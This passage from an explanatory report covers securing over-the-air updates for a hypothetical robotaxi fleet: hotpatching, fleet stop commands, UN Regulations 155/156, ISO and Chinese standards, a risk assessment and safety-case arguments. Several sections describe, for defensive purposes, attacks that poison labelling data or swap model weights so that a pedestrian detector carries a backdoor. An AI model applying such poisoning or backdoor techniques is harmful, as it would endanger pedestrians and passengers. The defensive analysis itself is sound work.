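| Increase in software size | 6.45% | 6.34% |
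| Delay at each check, no patch for the task | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Delay at each check, with patches | 3.9 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Longest pause while storing a patch | 69 | 44 |
| Pause if the memory had to be erased first | 5,920 | 5,920 |

They also patched a less urgent task while running a stand-in for a braking task that had to finish within 500 microseconds. The stand-in never missed that deadline. Erasing the memory first, as a conventional update does, would have caused a pause almost 12 times as long.

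Patchlings also fixed seven known flaws in the two operating systems. One function took 6.01 microseconds with the Patchlings fix, compared with 1.55 with the ordinary fix, so developers still have to check how much a patch slows the code.

These results are encouraging for a prototype, but the researchers didn't test it in a car, certify it to the highest safety level, or measure how much testing time it saves. The prototype can't fully withdraw a patch, although an empty patch can override it. Because it patches program code, it couldn't repair a backdoored neural network.

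Patchlings relies on the controller's existing signature checks, so the controller would accept a malicious patch that had a valid signature. Because a hotpatch can take effect without a restart, it could change the braking software while the car is moving. An operator that uses hotpatching should still require the car to be parked when a patch is applied.

### Stopping the fleet

If every car is running a version 8 that crashes once per 1,000 miles, stopping the fleet within ten minutes instead of an hour reduces serious crashes from about 83 to 14. The operator first has to notice the problem and decide to send a stop command.

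A sudden stop is dangerous too. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Some were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The hypothetical fleet is about 100 times as large as the group that stopped in Wuhan.

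A gentler method is to stop offering rides but let cars finish their current trips. An operator can also halt rides in one area first. Thompson (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Firm Halts Rides After Vehicles Go Rogue*, reports that a self-driving car company extended a local halt to the rest of the United States in November 2026.

Whether the operator should stop the cars immediately or let them finish their trips depends on how sure it is that version 8 is dangerous. Suppose each car has five miles left. If version 8 is as bad as assumed, letting all 10,000 cars finish leads to about 50 serious crashes. If each car that stops suddenly in traffic has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious crash, stopping them all leads to about ten. Stopping immediately is then better if the operator thinks there is more than a 20% chance that version 8 is that dangerous. If the cars have an independent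 fallback that can pull over safely, the operator can justify stopping them on much weaker evidence.

The stop command is also an attractive target, because anyone who can send it can block roads in every city where the operator works. It should have its own cryptographic keys and should only be able to stop a car, not steer it or install anything. Requiring two people to approve the command makes misuse harder, but a five-minute wait for the second person would lead to about seven more serious crashes. One compromise is to let a single employee halt new rides anywhere or stop the cars in one city, but require two people to stop the whole fleet immediately.

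An attacker might also try to prevent a stop. A malicious version 8 could ignore the command, so the command should go to the independent monitor instead. The attacker could still block the command by jamming the phone network. The operator could make each car obtain a fresh signed permission every few minutes and stop if none arrives, but then jamming or an ordinary outage would stop the cars. The Los Angeles Times reported that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 stopped many of Waymo's cars.

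A car that loses its permission could instead finish its trip and then park. Jamming would still take cars out of service, but it wouldn't strand passengers in traffic. However, a car running a malicious version 8 would keep driving for a few more miles, with only the monitor to prevent a crash.

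## What cybersecurity and software-update rules require

Offline keys, second reviewers and independent monitors cost money and slow releases, so an operator might be tempted to skip them. In much of the world, a regulator must approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. Two United Nations regulations make a secure update system a condition of this approval, known as type approval.

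The regulations apply in countries that have adopted them, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union, so the hypothetical fleet would need both approvals in Milan. It would not need them in Phoenix, because the United States has manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### UN Regulation 155 and the cybersecurity management system

Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024, according to slides by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis.

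*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a manufacturer to first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities it uses to find, rate and reduce the risks from attacks. The system must cover development, production and the years afterwards, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The manufacturer must show how it tests security, keeps its risk assessment current and watches for attacks on vehicles that customers already own.

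The manufacturer must also show how it manages its dependence on suppliers. This matters for updates because outside companies stay in continuous contact with the manufacturer to run them, as Sghaier and colleagues note.

The certificate lasts at most three years, though the authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate. An operator that releases software monthly could issue up to 36 releases under one certificate. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The example fleet would drive 730 million miles between annual reports.

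The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe" but sets no deadline. By one count, Volkswagen took 18 months to fix the Bluetooth flaws in the ID.4. A regulator could call that unreasonable, and Volkswagen could answer that the fix needed testing and approval, but nothing in the regulation's text would settle the dispute.

The second step is approval of the vehicle type. The manufacturer carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the car's interactions with outside systems, and puts proportionate protections in place. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment. It must refuse approval if, for example, the manufacturer ignored a threat on the regulation's list or did too little testing.

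### The update threats in Annex 5

Annex 5 lists the threats and gives a mitigation for each. The table shows the threats most relevant to updates, and its last column applies the attacks from earlier sections to the annex's wording.

| Threat | Mitigation in the annex | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker compromises the update procedure, over the air or in a workshop | Secure update procedures | Which checks make a procedure secure |
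| An attacker alters the software before the update process, which itself stays intact | Secure update procedures | How to notice the change, since a secure procedure would deliver the altered file |
| An attacker compromises the software provider's signing keys | Security controls for storing keys | Whether the key may be online, and how many people must sign |
| An attacker blocks the update server or network | Controls on the servers, and recovery measures after an outage | How long a car may keep driving without a safety fix |
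| An attacker replays old messages to downgrade a computer's software | The vehicle verifies that messages are authentic and unaltered | How to reject an old release that is authentic and unaltered |

The second row describes the swapped or poisoned model almost exactly, but the mitigation doesn't fit the threat, because the protection has to be in place before the operator signs the file. That protection comes from build records, separate approvals and controls on the training data.

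The row on stolen keys has a similar weakness. An operator could keep its only signing key in a secure device on an internet-connected server and plausibly claim to have controls for storing the key. An attacker who controls the server could still use the device to sign a malicious file.

The annex isn't meant to be a complete checklist. If a listed mitigation is not sufficient for a risk, the manufacturer must find another that is. A manufacturer that takes this duty seriously will end up with something like offline keys and release counters, but one that wants to do the minimum has some room to argue that the listed mitigations are enough. The result then depends on how strongly the authority objects.

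Other entries cover misuse of access by staff, software bugs, and unauthorised changes to settings such as brake data. The entry on settings could also cover changes to a detection threshold. No entry mentions an AI model, its weights or its training data. A backdoor fits one item in the annex's list of possible effects, "Software altered but no operational effects", at least until someone presents the trigger to the car.

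### UN Regulation 156 and the record of each update

Regulation 156 deals specifically with software updates, whether or not anyone attacks them. The Spanish text, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. Model weights are digital data, so they should count as software even though the regulation doesn't name them.

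The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its software update management system, the set of processes it uses to plan, check, deliver and record updates. Like the cybersecurity certificate, this one lasts up to three years. If it expires, approvals already granted under Regulation 156 stay valid, whereas the authority may withdraw approvals that depend on an expired cybersecurity certificate.

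Suppose the operator's robotaxis need approval and it wants to send out version 8. The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version, the hardware it runs on, and data for detecting changes, such as a hash. It must also work out which other systems depend on the one it is updating, choose the target vehicles, and confirm before release that the update suits their last known configuration. These duties fairly directly address the problem of a new detector running with an old planner.

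The compatibility check relies on the car's "last known" configuration. If an attacker has made the car report a false configuration, the manufacturer could complete the check correctly and still send the wrong combination.

The record for version 8 would also have to include its purpose, the systems it may affect and the conditions for installing it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), as published in English in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires confirmation that the update has passed verification and validation. It doesn't set a pass mark, such as the share of pedestrians a detector must find.

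The manufacturer must show that it reasonably protects updates from manipulation before the update process begins, and that it protects the process itself, including the development of the delivery system. This addresses the swapped model better than the mitigation in Regulation 155 does, because it applies at the stage where the swap happens. The vehicle must then protect the update's authenticity and integrity and prevent invalid updates, as far as is reasonable.

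### Whether an update affects the approval

Before each release, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects a type-approved system, including whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". An update raises nearly the same question for a safety case, but here it concerns the approval tests, which may be a small part of the evidence that a robotaxi is safe.

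Suppose version 8 also supplies the car's automatic emergency braking, which the authority approved after tests with version 7. A new detection threshold could change when the car brakes for a pedestrian. If the old test results no longer apply, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. If the manufacturer concludes that they still apply, it records its reasons and may release the update without asking the authority.

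The manufacturer initially makes this judgment itself, and it is difficult to make for an AI model. An engineer can often tell which functions an edit to ordinary code will affect, but retraining changes nearly every weight, so repeating the tests may be the only convincing way to show that the old results still hold.

Requiring approval for every update would make cars safer by delaying bad updates, but it would also create danger by delaying good ones. Volkswagen said that repeating its approval process was one reason older cars took so long to get the ID.4 fix.

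The check covers only changes that the manufacturer knows about. If an attacker swaps the weights and the manufacturer doesn't notice, the manufacturer will assess the wrong file.

Updates to cars already on the road raise a further legal problem, because type-approval law covers the design while national registration law covers the individual vehicle. Zastrow wrote in 2021 that national and regional laws still needed harmonising before manufacturers could send approval-relevant updates to registered vehicles everywhere.

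### The software identification number

Regulation 156 created the RX software identification number (RXSWIN), which identifies all the software in a vehicle that matters to approval under a particular regulation. For steering, which Regulation 79 covers, the RXSWIN would begin with "RX79" and continue with the manufacturer's own number for that software, according to the testing company UL's *software update management systems according unece r156*.

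An inspector must be able to read the number through a standard connection, at least the diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions that correspond to each number, with hashes or similar data for checking them. The manufacturer must also protect the number in the car from unauthorised changes.

The RXSWIN doesn't prove that a car is in its validated configuration. Under the regulation's original text, the number has to change only when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. If the manufacturer decides that version 8 doesn't affect any approval, cars with version 7 and cars with version 8 can show the same number. A car can also show that number after somebody has replaced its model weights, because reading the number doesn't check the model's hash. The hashes in the register are therefore more useful for a safety case than the RXSWIN.

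The UN has since revised these provisions. *UN R156* (2024), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a draft that would have made the RXSWIN compulsory and let countries stop first registrations of vehicles without one by 2028. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) describes the later proposal more generally, as an update of the RXSWIN requirements. According to *UN R156*, the UN's World Forum for vehicle rules adopted an amended version by 42 votes to none. This version became binding on 4 June 2026 under the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026).

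GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would add software identification numbers to the rules for braking, steering and several other systems. Manufacturers would also have to tell the testers which hardware and software influence a system's performance. That could link a test report more closely to the software that produced the result.

### Safe installation and recovery

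The manufacturer must show how it will assess whether installing an over-the-air update during a drive could affect safety. If it could, the vehicle must be impossible to drive until the installation is finished. The driver also must not be able to use functions that would endanger the vehicle or interrupt the update.

Some updates need skilled work afterwards. If version 8 required recalibrating a camera, the operator could install it only with a qualified person present or in control. This is far easier for a robotaxi operator at its depots than for a carmaker in customers' driveways.

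If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. UL mentions only the first option, which is the stricter reading. The vehicle also needs enough power to finish the update, and the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded.

These duties would have given little protection against the Jeep update of October 2025. The update installed successfully, so the recovery rule did not apply when the vehicles later lost power on the road. The rule also doesn't specify how a manufacturer can allow a return to version 7 without making it easier for an attacker to do the same.

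### What ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 24089 add

The UN regulations mostly set out what a manufacturer must achieve. Two international standards, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 24089, describe how engineers can do the work. Neither is law by itself, but a manufacturer can have good reason to follow them, because its customers may require it and regulators know them. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434 and that ISO 24089 is the nearest standard to Regulation 156.

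ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering from the first design until the end of support. It includes a method for rating attacks, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), and divides cybersecurity work between manufacturers and suppliers. It also requires a cybersecurity case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risks are acceptable. A footnote in Regulation 155 cites the standard as an example of what an authority's staff should know.

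VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* advises manufacturers to carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for each vehicle type, covering every threat in Annex 5, and to update it as new weaknesses emerge. VicOne sells software for this, but the advice follows from the regulation, which requires the risk assessment to be exhaustive and current.

ISO 24089 (2023) covers software update engineering. It applies to the company, the update servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign, which is the planned delivery of one release to a chosen set of vehicles. For version 8, a campaign plan would specify which cars should get it, what condition they must be in, how the operator will follow progress and what happens to cars where installation fails. The standard is most useful for making sure somebody is responsible for each step. It doesn't set the number of crashes or hard stops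 that should halt a rollout.

### A risk assessment for a tampered pedestrian detector

The following TARA is for the hypothetical fleet. The ratings are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

- **Asset:** the version 8 detection model, including its weights, threshold and preprocessing. The property to protect is its integrity.
- **Damage scenario:** a robotaxi doesn't brake for a pedestrian and kills them.
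- **Threat scenario:** an attacker changes the model before or during the update, so that it misses pedestrians.
- **Attack path:** the attacker gets into the operator's release systems, replaces the image and obtains valid signatures for it, and the cars install it.

ISO/SAE 21434 rates impact in four categories: safety, money, operations and privacy. A death receives the highest safety rating, "severe". The stolen fleet's financial and operational losses would also be large, but they can't raise the safety rating further.

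Feasibility depends on how much the attacker needs. The example uses a points scale modelled on one in an annex to the standard. More points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For a severe impact, those four levels give risk values of 5, 4, 3 and 2.

The first column covers the case where the keys are kept offline and three of the four are needed to sign. The second covers a single key kept on the update server. The third covers a different attack, in which a dishonest employee of a labelling company poisons the training data and the operator signs the result itself.

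| What the attacker needs | Offline keys | One online key | Poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over six months: 19 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | One expert: 6 | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Strictly confidential: 11 | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Difficult: 10 | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
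| Total | 52 | 14 | 17 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Medium |
| Risk value | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Moving the key online raises the risk value from 2 to 4, even though the model, the car and the possible harm are the same. The second total is also on the border of high feasibility. If a contractor's open wiki exposed the system's details, as in the audit that Kaspersky described, the attacker's knowledge would count as public and score no points. The total would fall to 11, feasibility would be high and the risk value would be 5.

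The third column shows why securing the signing key isn't enough for an operator. If the team considers only the key, moving it offline appears to reduce the risk to 2. But attackers tend to choose the easiest path, so the risk from a tampered model stays at 4 once the team also considers the labelling company.

The operator can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. Here it should reduce it, and the TARA could lead to these requirements:

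1. The driving computer may load a detection model only if its hash is in the current safety approval.
2. No single person or server may be able to approve a new hash or sign an image.
3. A second company rechecks at least 300 randomly chosen labels from every batch.

If 1% of the labels are bad, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of including at least one bad label. The operator can test the first two requirements by submitting a correctly signed image that lacks an approval and by having one employee try to release an update alone.

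The risk value has a serious limitation for a fleet because a fault that could kill one person gets the same top rating for safety impact as one that could kill hundreds on the same day. Two risks with a value of 4 can therefore differ enormously in potential harm. An operator should separately record how many cars each attack path can reach.

A manufacturer's risk ratings also affect type approval, because authorities concentrate their tests on the risks it rates as high. A team that gives its online key ten points too many would lower the key's risk value from 4 to 3 and make a test less likely. Even an honest manufacturer therefore has considerable influence over what authorities test.

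### The Chinese standards

China has two mandatory national standards that correspond roughly to the UN regulations. GB 44495-2024 covers vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 covers software updates. Under the timetable China published in August 2024, both have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and types approved earlier have until 1 January 2028 to comply.

Like the UN regulations, the Chinese standards require a management system and protections in the vehicle. They also specify test methods, including tests of how the vehicle checks an update package. A fixed test makes results easier to compare between companies, but manufacturers can prepare for it, and attackers aren't limited to the methods it covers.

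A test with an altered package would also miss a poisoned model that the operator had signed itself.

### The American rule on Chinese and Russian software

The US Department of Commerce issued its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. The rule bans certain software and hardware based on who made them, but doesn't set security requirements for updates. The department reasoned that the Chinese or Russian government could force a company to misuse its access.

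The software ban covers automated driving systems and the systems that connect a car to outside networks. As issued, it applies from model year 2027, so it affects cars that began to reach buyers in 2026. The ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Manufacturers with close enough ties to China or Russia may not sell connected cars with these systems in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

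The rule treats the manufacturer as a threat, but it covers only passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so it wouldn't apply to an electric bus like the Yutong that Ruter tested in Norway. It also doesn't protect against someone stealing an American operator's signing key.

The ban lets carmakers keep using covered software from before 17 March 2026, as long as no company subject to the ban maintains or changes it after that date. This means the original supplier can't send a security fix, so the carmaker has to take over code it didn't write, replace it, or leave the flaw open.

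### The rules compared

| Rule | Legal force | Demand on the update channel | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding for type approval in countries that apply it | Assess and reduce listed threats, including altered software and stolen keys | Not mentioned |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding for type approval in countries that apply it | Protect and record updates, and check their effect on approvals | Not named, but "software" includes digital data |
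| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Rate attack paths and set security requirements | No separate treatment |
| ISO 24089 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Manage servers, packages, vehicles and campaigns | No separate treatment |
| GB 44495 | Mandatory in China | Protect the vehicle, with set test methods | No separate treatment |
| GB 44496 | Mandatory in China | Manage and install updates safely | No separate treatment |
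| US connected-vehicle rule | Binding in the United States | None on security; restricts who may supply the software | Covers automated driving software as a whole |

Other documents come closer to addressing the gap in the last column. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products, and PAS 11281 covers the effect of security on safety. The UN also has a new regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185.

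### What an approval proves

A manufacturer with both UN approvals has persuaded an authority that it has suitable processes, that its risk assessment covers the listed threats, and that a sample of its protections worked on a test vehicle. The approvals are useful because an authority that did its job should have noticed if a car installed unsigned software or if the company had nobody responsible for responding to attacks.

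The audit of the company and the examination of the vehicle are different tasks, and the Italian Type Approval Authority's guidelines (2022) set out separate applications and reports for each. According to slides from SIP-adus (2021), a Japanese research programme on automated driving, the risk assessment also covers the servers and factories. But the two regulations prescribe tests only for the vehicle. An authority can approve the update servers on the basis of documents and interviews, although an attacker who controls those servers could reach all 10,000 cars.

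Approval also comes before most of the software the cars will run. Regulation 155 defines a vehicle type partly by its electronic architecture and external connections, and installing new model weights changes neither. The manufacturer has to notify the authority of a modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity or the required documents. Routinely retraining the detector may affect neither, so an approval could remain valid through dozens of models the authority has never seen.

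Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules consistently. Regulation 155 requires each authority to share its assessment methods with the others before granting its first approval, and a working group settles disagreements. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* lists two reports from implementation workshops in the first half of 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a September 2025 proposal that each Regulation 156 certificate state which version of the regulation it covers, because the revised version may require changes to the management system.

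Responsibility for older cars is also unclear. Under Regulation 155, the management system is expected to work until the last vehicle of a type is gone, perhaps 20 years after production ends. GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production* describes a document with questions about the legal basis for such duties after production stops and which authority they concern. If the legal basis is weak, the cars with the oldest software could have the least supervision.

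Robotaxis raise another question about responsibility, because one company may build the car and another may add the driving system. In March 2026 the carmakers' association OICA submitted a paper on managing updates for vehicles that several companies build in stages, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*. Until regulators settle this, the carmaker and the operator could each have a certificate for its own updates without either being responsible for the combination installed in the car.

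Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works. Authorities share approvals and supporting documents through a secure database, which protects trade secrets and details that might help attackers. But passengers and researchers can't use it to find out how many protections an authority tested or what it made the manufacturer fix. An operator that cites a type approval in its safety case should therefore attach the underlying risk assessment and test reports, and state which software version the authority's testers used.

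## Building and maintaining a safety case that covers update attacks

A type approval gives the robotaxi operator some evidence, but the operator still has to write the argument that connects that evidence to the cars on the road. Several standards describe what this argument should contain, but most focus on unintended failures and leave deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standards.

### What the standards ask of the argument

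PAS 11281, a British code of practice, goes furthest in bringing attacks into the safety case. The first edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), recommends that every safety case include evidence that the company has managed its security risks adequately. The case should cover the product's whole life and use evidence from suppliers. The company should also work out how much the case's conclusion depends on assumptions about attackers' abilities and motives.

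Two of the code's recommendations apply directly to updates. A company should assess how an update affects safety before updating a safety-relevant system, and it should not install an update whose authenticity and integrity it can't verify. The code also warns about suppliers' parts that contain malicious code or unauthorised changes to configuration and reference data. That wording would cover changes to a detection threshold or a camera's calibration, and arguably to a model's weights.

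A company can depart from these recommendations if it can justify doing so. The University of York, in its guidance on applying the code, expects it to be challenging for industry.

BSI has since revised the code to bring it up to date with other security standards and align it with BSI's wider set of standards for self-driving vehicles, according to *PAS 11281:2026* (2026). The scope is almost the same as in 2018, though the new description explicitly mentions cyber, physical and "cyber-physical" risks. BSI's summary doesn't mention a new approach to safety cases, so an operator that followed the 2018 edition may not have to restructure its argument, but it should compare the clauses before claiming to follow the new edition.

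UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists the topics a safety case must address and lets the company choose the argument. For security, it mainly requires a plan and leaves the methods to other standards. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, including training data and the argument that an AI component is safe. Its stated scope is unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and doesn't list deliberate tampering. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems. It covers cybersecurity where it overlaps with safety, but leaves the detailed engineering to standards such as ISO/SAE 21434.

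This division of labour can leave some attacks unchecked. For example, an operator's AI team could check the training data for honest mistakes while its security team guards the signing keys, and neither might look for a labeller who deliberately poisons the data.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

A new United Nations regulation will make a safety case part of type approval for cars that drive themselves, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system covering the driving system's full life cycle, UN News (2026) reports. The regulation relies more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring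 of cars in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

The regulation was not yet in force in June 2026, although press reports described the rules as adopted. The World Forum for vehicle rules had approved the text after late changes to the requirements for fallbacks and data recording. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in a notice issued on 30 July, with the number 185 in brackets. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A UN official expects it to take effect that month, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

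The World Forum also approved a parallel global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own laws whether they use type approval or let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The robotaxis in Phoenix would have to meet it only if the United States wrote it into law.

According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle-security company, both texts treat cybersecurity as a duty throughout the vehicle's life and stay consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. The weaknesses of those regulations, such as not mentioning training data, may therefore carry over unless an authority asks about them when it reviews the safety case. A careful human driver is also an awkward benchmark for attacks, because a single attack could make 10,000 vehicles overlook pedestrians at the same time, which could not happen with human drivers.

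| Document | What it asks for | How it treats deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|
| PAS 11281 | Evidence in the safety case that the company has managed security risks | As part of the safety case |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous product | Mainly through a security plan, with methods left to other standards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument that the AI component is safe | Not among the causes of harm in its stated scope |
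| ISO/TS 5083 | Guidance on designing and testing the driving system | Where security overlaps with safety, with details left to other standards |
| UN regulation on automated driving | A safety case and an audited safety management system | Consistent with Regulations 155 and 156 |

### A template for over-the-air updates

An operator can start its argument from an assurance case template, which outlines the claims and describes the evidence each one needs. *Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates*, by Chowdhury, Lesiuta and colleagues, presents a template that researchers at McMaster University and Toyota developed.

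Their top claim is that a system in the car behaves as required, without making the vehicle unsafe or vulnerable to attack, over its expected lifetime. Six claims support it:

- The requirements are correct.
- The system meets them.
- It stays safe when somebody maintains it.
- People operate it within the assumed conditions.
- The company manages configurations properly.
- The company manages changes properly.

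Updates are part of maintenance. A mechanic who installs software can also check that it works, but an over-the-air update involves no mechanic. Chowdhury and colleagues mention an infotainment update that made a car's head-up display restart repeatedly, with bright purple flashes that distracted the driver. A mechanic would probably have noticed the fault. The safety case therefore needs another way to check that an update works, such as an automatic check after installation or a short test drive.

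The company writes acceptance criteria for each piece of evidence in the template before development begins. This makes it harder for a team to decide later that whatever evidence it has is good enough.

The researchers tried their criteria on Uptane's sample code. One criterion was that the car must protect its requests to the time server, but the sample code sent them unsigned. An attacker could alter the requests so that only some of the car's computers got the new time. If the manufacturer had set these computers to refuse updates without a recent time, the car could end up with a mixture of old and new software. Signing the requests solves this problem.

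That is a good result for a checklist, although it is only one example. The template also covers only the protection of the download, so it would not reveal that somebody had poisoned version 8 before the operator signed it. Chowdhury and colleagues based the template on an older security guidebook, SAE J3061, because ISO/SAE 21434 was still unfinished.

### An argument for the robotaxi fleet

The operator's top claim about updates could be that every vehicle runs a validated configuration while driving, except for lapses totaling no more than 7,300 miles a year across the fleet. That was the earlier limit for an attack that causes one serious crash per thousand miles. This claim is more useful than saying that every vehicle always runs a validated configuration, because a single car with an old map would make that false, and no evidence could show that it was true of 10,000 cars at every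 moment.

The operator needs a list of its validated configurations. Each entry should include the hash of every image in the car, including the images for the telematics unit and the brakes, and the hardware they run on. It also has to state what it assumes about attackers. Here are four possible assumptions:

- Attackers know the design of the cars in detail.
- They can read, change or block anything on the phone network.
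- They can take over any one server or any one employee's account.
- They can't get three of the four keys that sign images.

Five claims then support the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers tested the exact image that the operator approved | The test team's signed statement, with the image's hash | Somebody swapped the weights before the test team computed the hash |
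| Only approved images can get valid signatures | Signing logs, and a trial in which one employee tries to release an image alone | Two key holders keep their keys in the same safe |
| Cars install only complete, current releases | Tests with forged, expired and mismatched files on every type of computer | The brake controller does only partial verification |
| Cars keep running what they installed | Secure boot tests, and remote attestation at every start | An attacker changes the weights in memory after the check |
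| The operator detects and stops a car with the wrong configuration in time | Timed rehearsals, including one with the phone network down | The car sends false reports |

The claims about testing, signing and installation together mean that a car starts with a validated configuration. The claim that cars keep running what they installed extends this to when they are driving. All four might still fail, so the last claim limits how long a failure can continue. For example, if the operator can't stop a compromised car within a day, each such car uses up 200 of the 7,300 miles.

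The argument is partly circular, because the claim about installation depends on the car's update software doing its checks properly, and that software is part of the configuration and gets updated too. An attacker who has replaced it can make the car accept any update and report no problems. Secure boot helps because it starts from code that nobody can change. The operator can also have mechanics read the hashes from some cars by cable, using equipment that doesn't rely on the car's own software. Checking 300 randomly chosen cars would very probably reveal wrong files if 1% of the fleet had them, but if only one car had been altered, the sample would have only a 3% chance of including it.

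These five claims don't cover poisoned training data, so the overall safety case needs a separate claim that the validated configuration is acceptably safe even if someone tampered with its training data. Evidence for that claim could include rechecked labels, searches for triggers, and tests showing that the independent monitor stops the car when the model fails. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the signatures, and the operator should say so in the safety case.

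### Recording a defeater

The table above describes each defeater in only a few words, which isn't enough for someone who has to reconsider it two years later. *Defeater Cards* proposes a standard form with six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. The researchers reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, such as recording which version of the system it concerns and what risk remains after any fix.

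The operator's card for the attack on weights in memory might look like this.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | A car may be driving with different weights from those it checked at start-up. This challenges the claim that cars keep running what they installed. |
| Why | Attestation describes the model only at the moment of loading. The team assumes that attackers can't run their own code on the driving computer. |
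| Who | One specialist in hardware security and one in pedestrian detection |
| When | Any time after start-up. Reopen the card if anyone finds a way to run code on the driving computer. |
| Where | The driving computer's memory, in every car |
| How | Hash the weights again between trips. A change that lasts for only one trip would escape this check, so some risk remains. |
| Status | Residual |

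The most useful entry is probably the instruction to reopen the card. Without it, the team might fix a newly discovered flaw in the driving computer without noticing that the flaw had also invalidated an assumption in the safety case.

In one of the researchers' examples, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case had treated the combination as redundancy, but the card records that a badly calibrated sensor can make the errors worse. The card also notes that the proposed fix isn't available on every type of drone, whereas an ordinary safety case might have recorded only that a fix existed.

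The method has had little testing, with two worked examples in the paper and no study of how safety teams use the cards. A company could also engage in what the researchers call defeater hacking, filling in dozens of cards about minor problems and leaving out the serious ones. Someone outside the team should therefore be able to add a card.

### One joint case or two linked cases

An operator can put safety and security in one argument or keep two separate cases that refer to each other.

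A joint case is needed mainly because safety and security requirements can conflict. If a car can't reach the server that confirms its configuration, the safety team might want it to finish its trip so that it doesn't stop in traffic, while the security team might want it to stop immediately in case an attacker is blocking the connection. If each team writes its own case, both can look complete while the car has contradictory instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that separate analyses can create new hazards in this way and miss dangers that arise only when a fault and an attack combine. They prefer a single analysis of hazards and threats.

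Separate safety and security cases have practical advantages. A safety team normally shares what it knows about a hazard so that others can avoid it, whereas details of an unfixed security flaw can help an attacker. The security case also changes faster, because someone may discover a new flaw at any time. In a single document, every such discovery could reopen the review of arguments about stopping distances. In slides on combining the two fields, Johnson (2021) also points out a shortage of people with the right security skills and likens combining the two kinds of risk to comparing apples and oranges.

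Johnson proposes the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, in which safety and security teams work independently but meet at set synchronisation points to exchange specified information. *Managing Complexity and Uncertainty of System Safety and Cyber Security Using SSAF* argues that separate teams, models and processes can work as long as the right information passes between them at the right time. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, uses the same framework in its *Security Informed Safety* guidance (2025), which explains how to structure a case covering both safety and security. The club is still working on its principles for evaluating risk, according to its project page.

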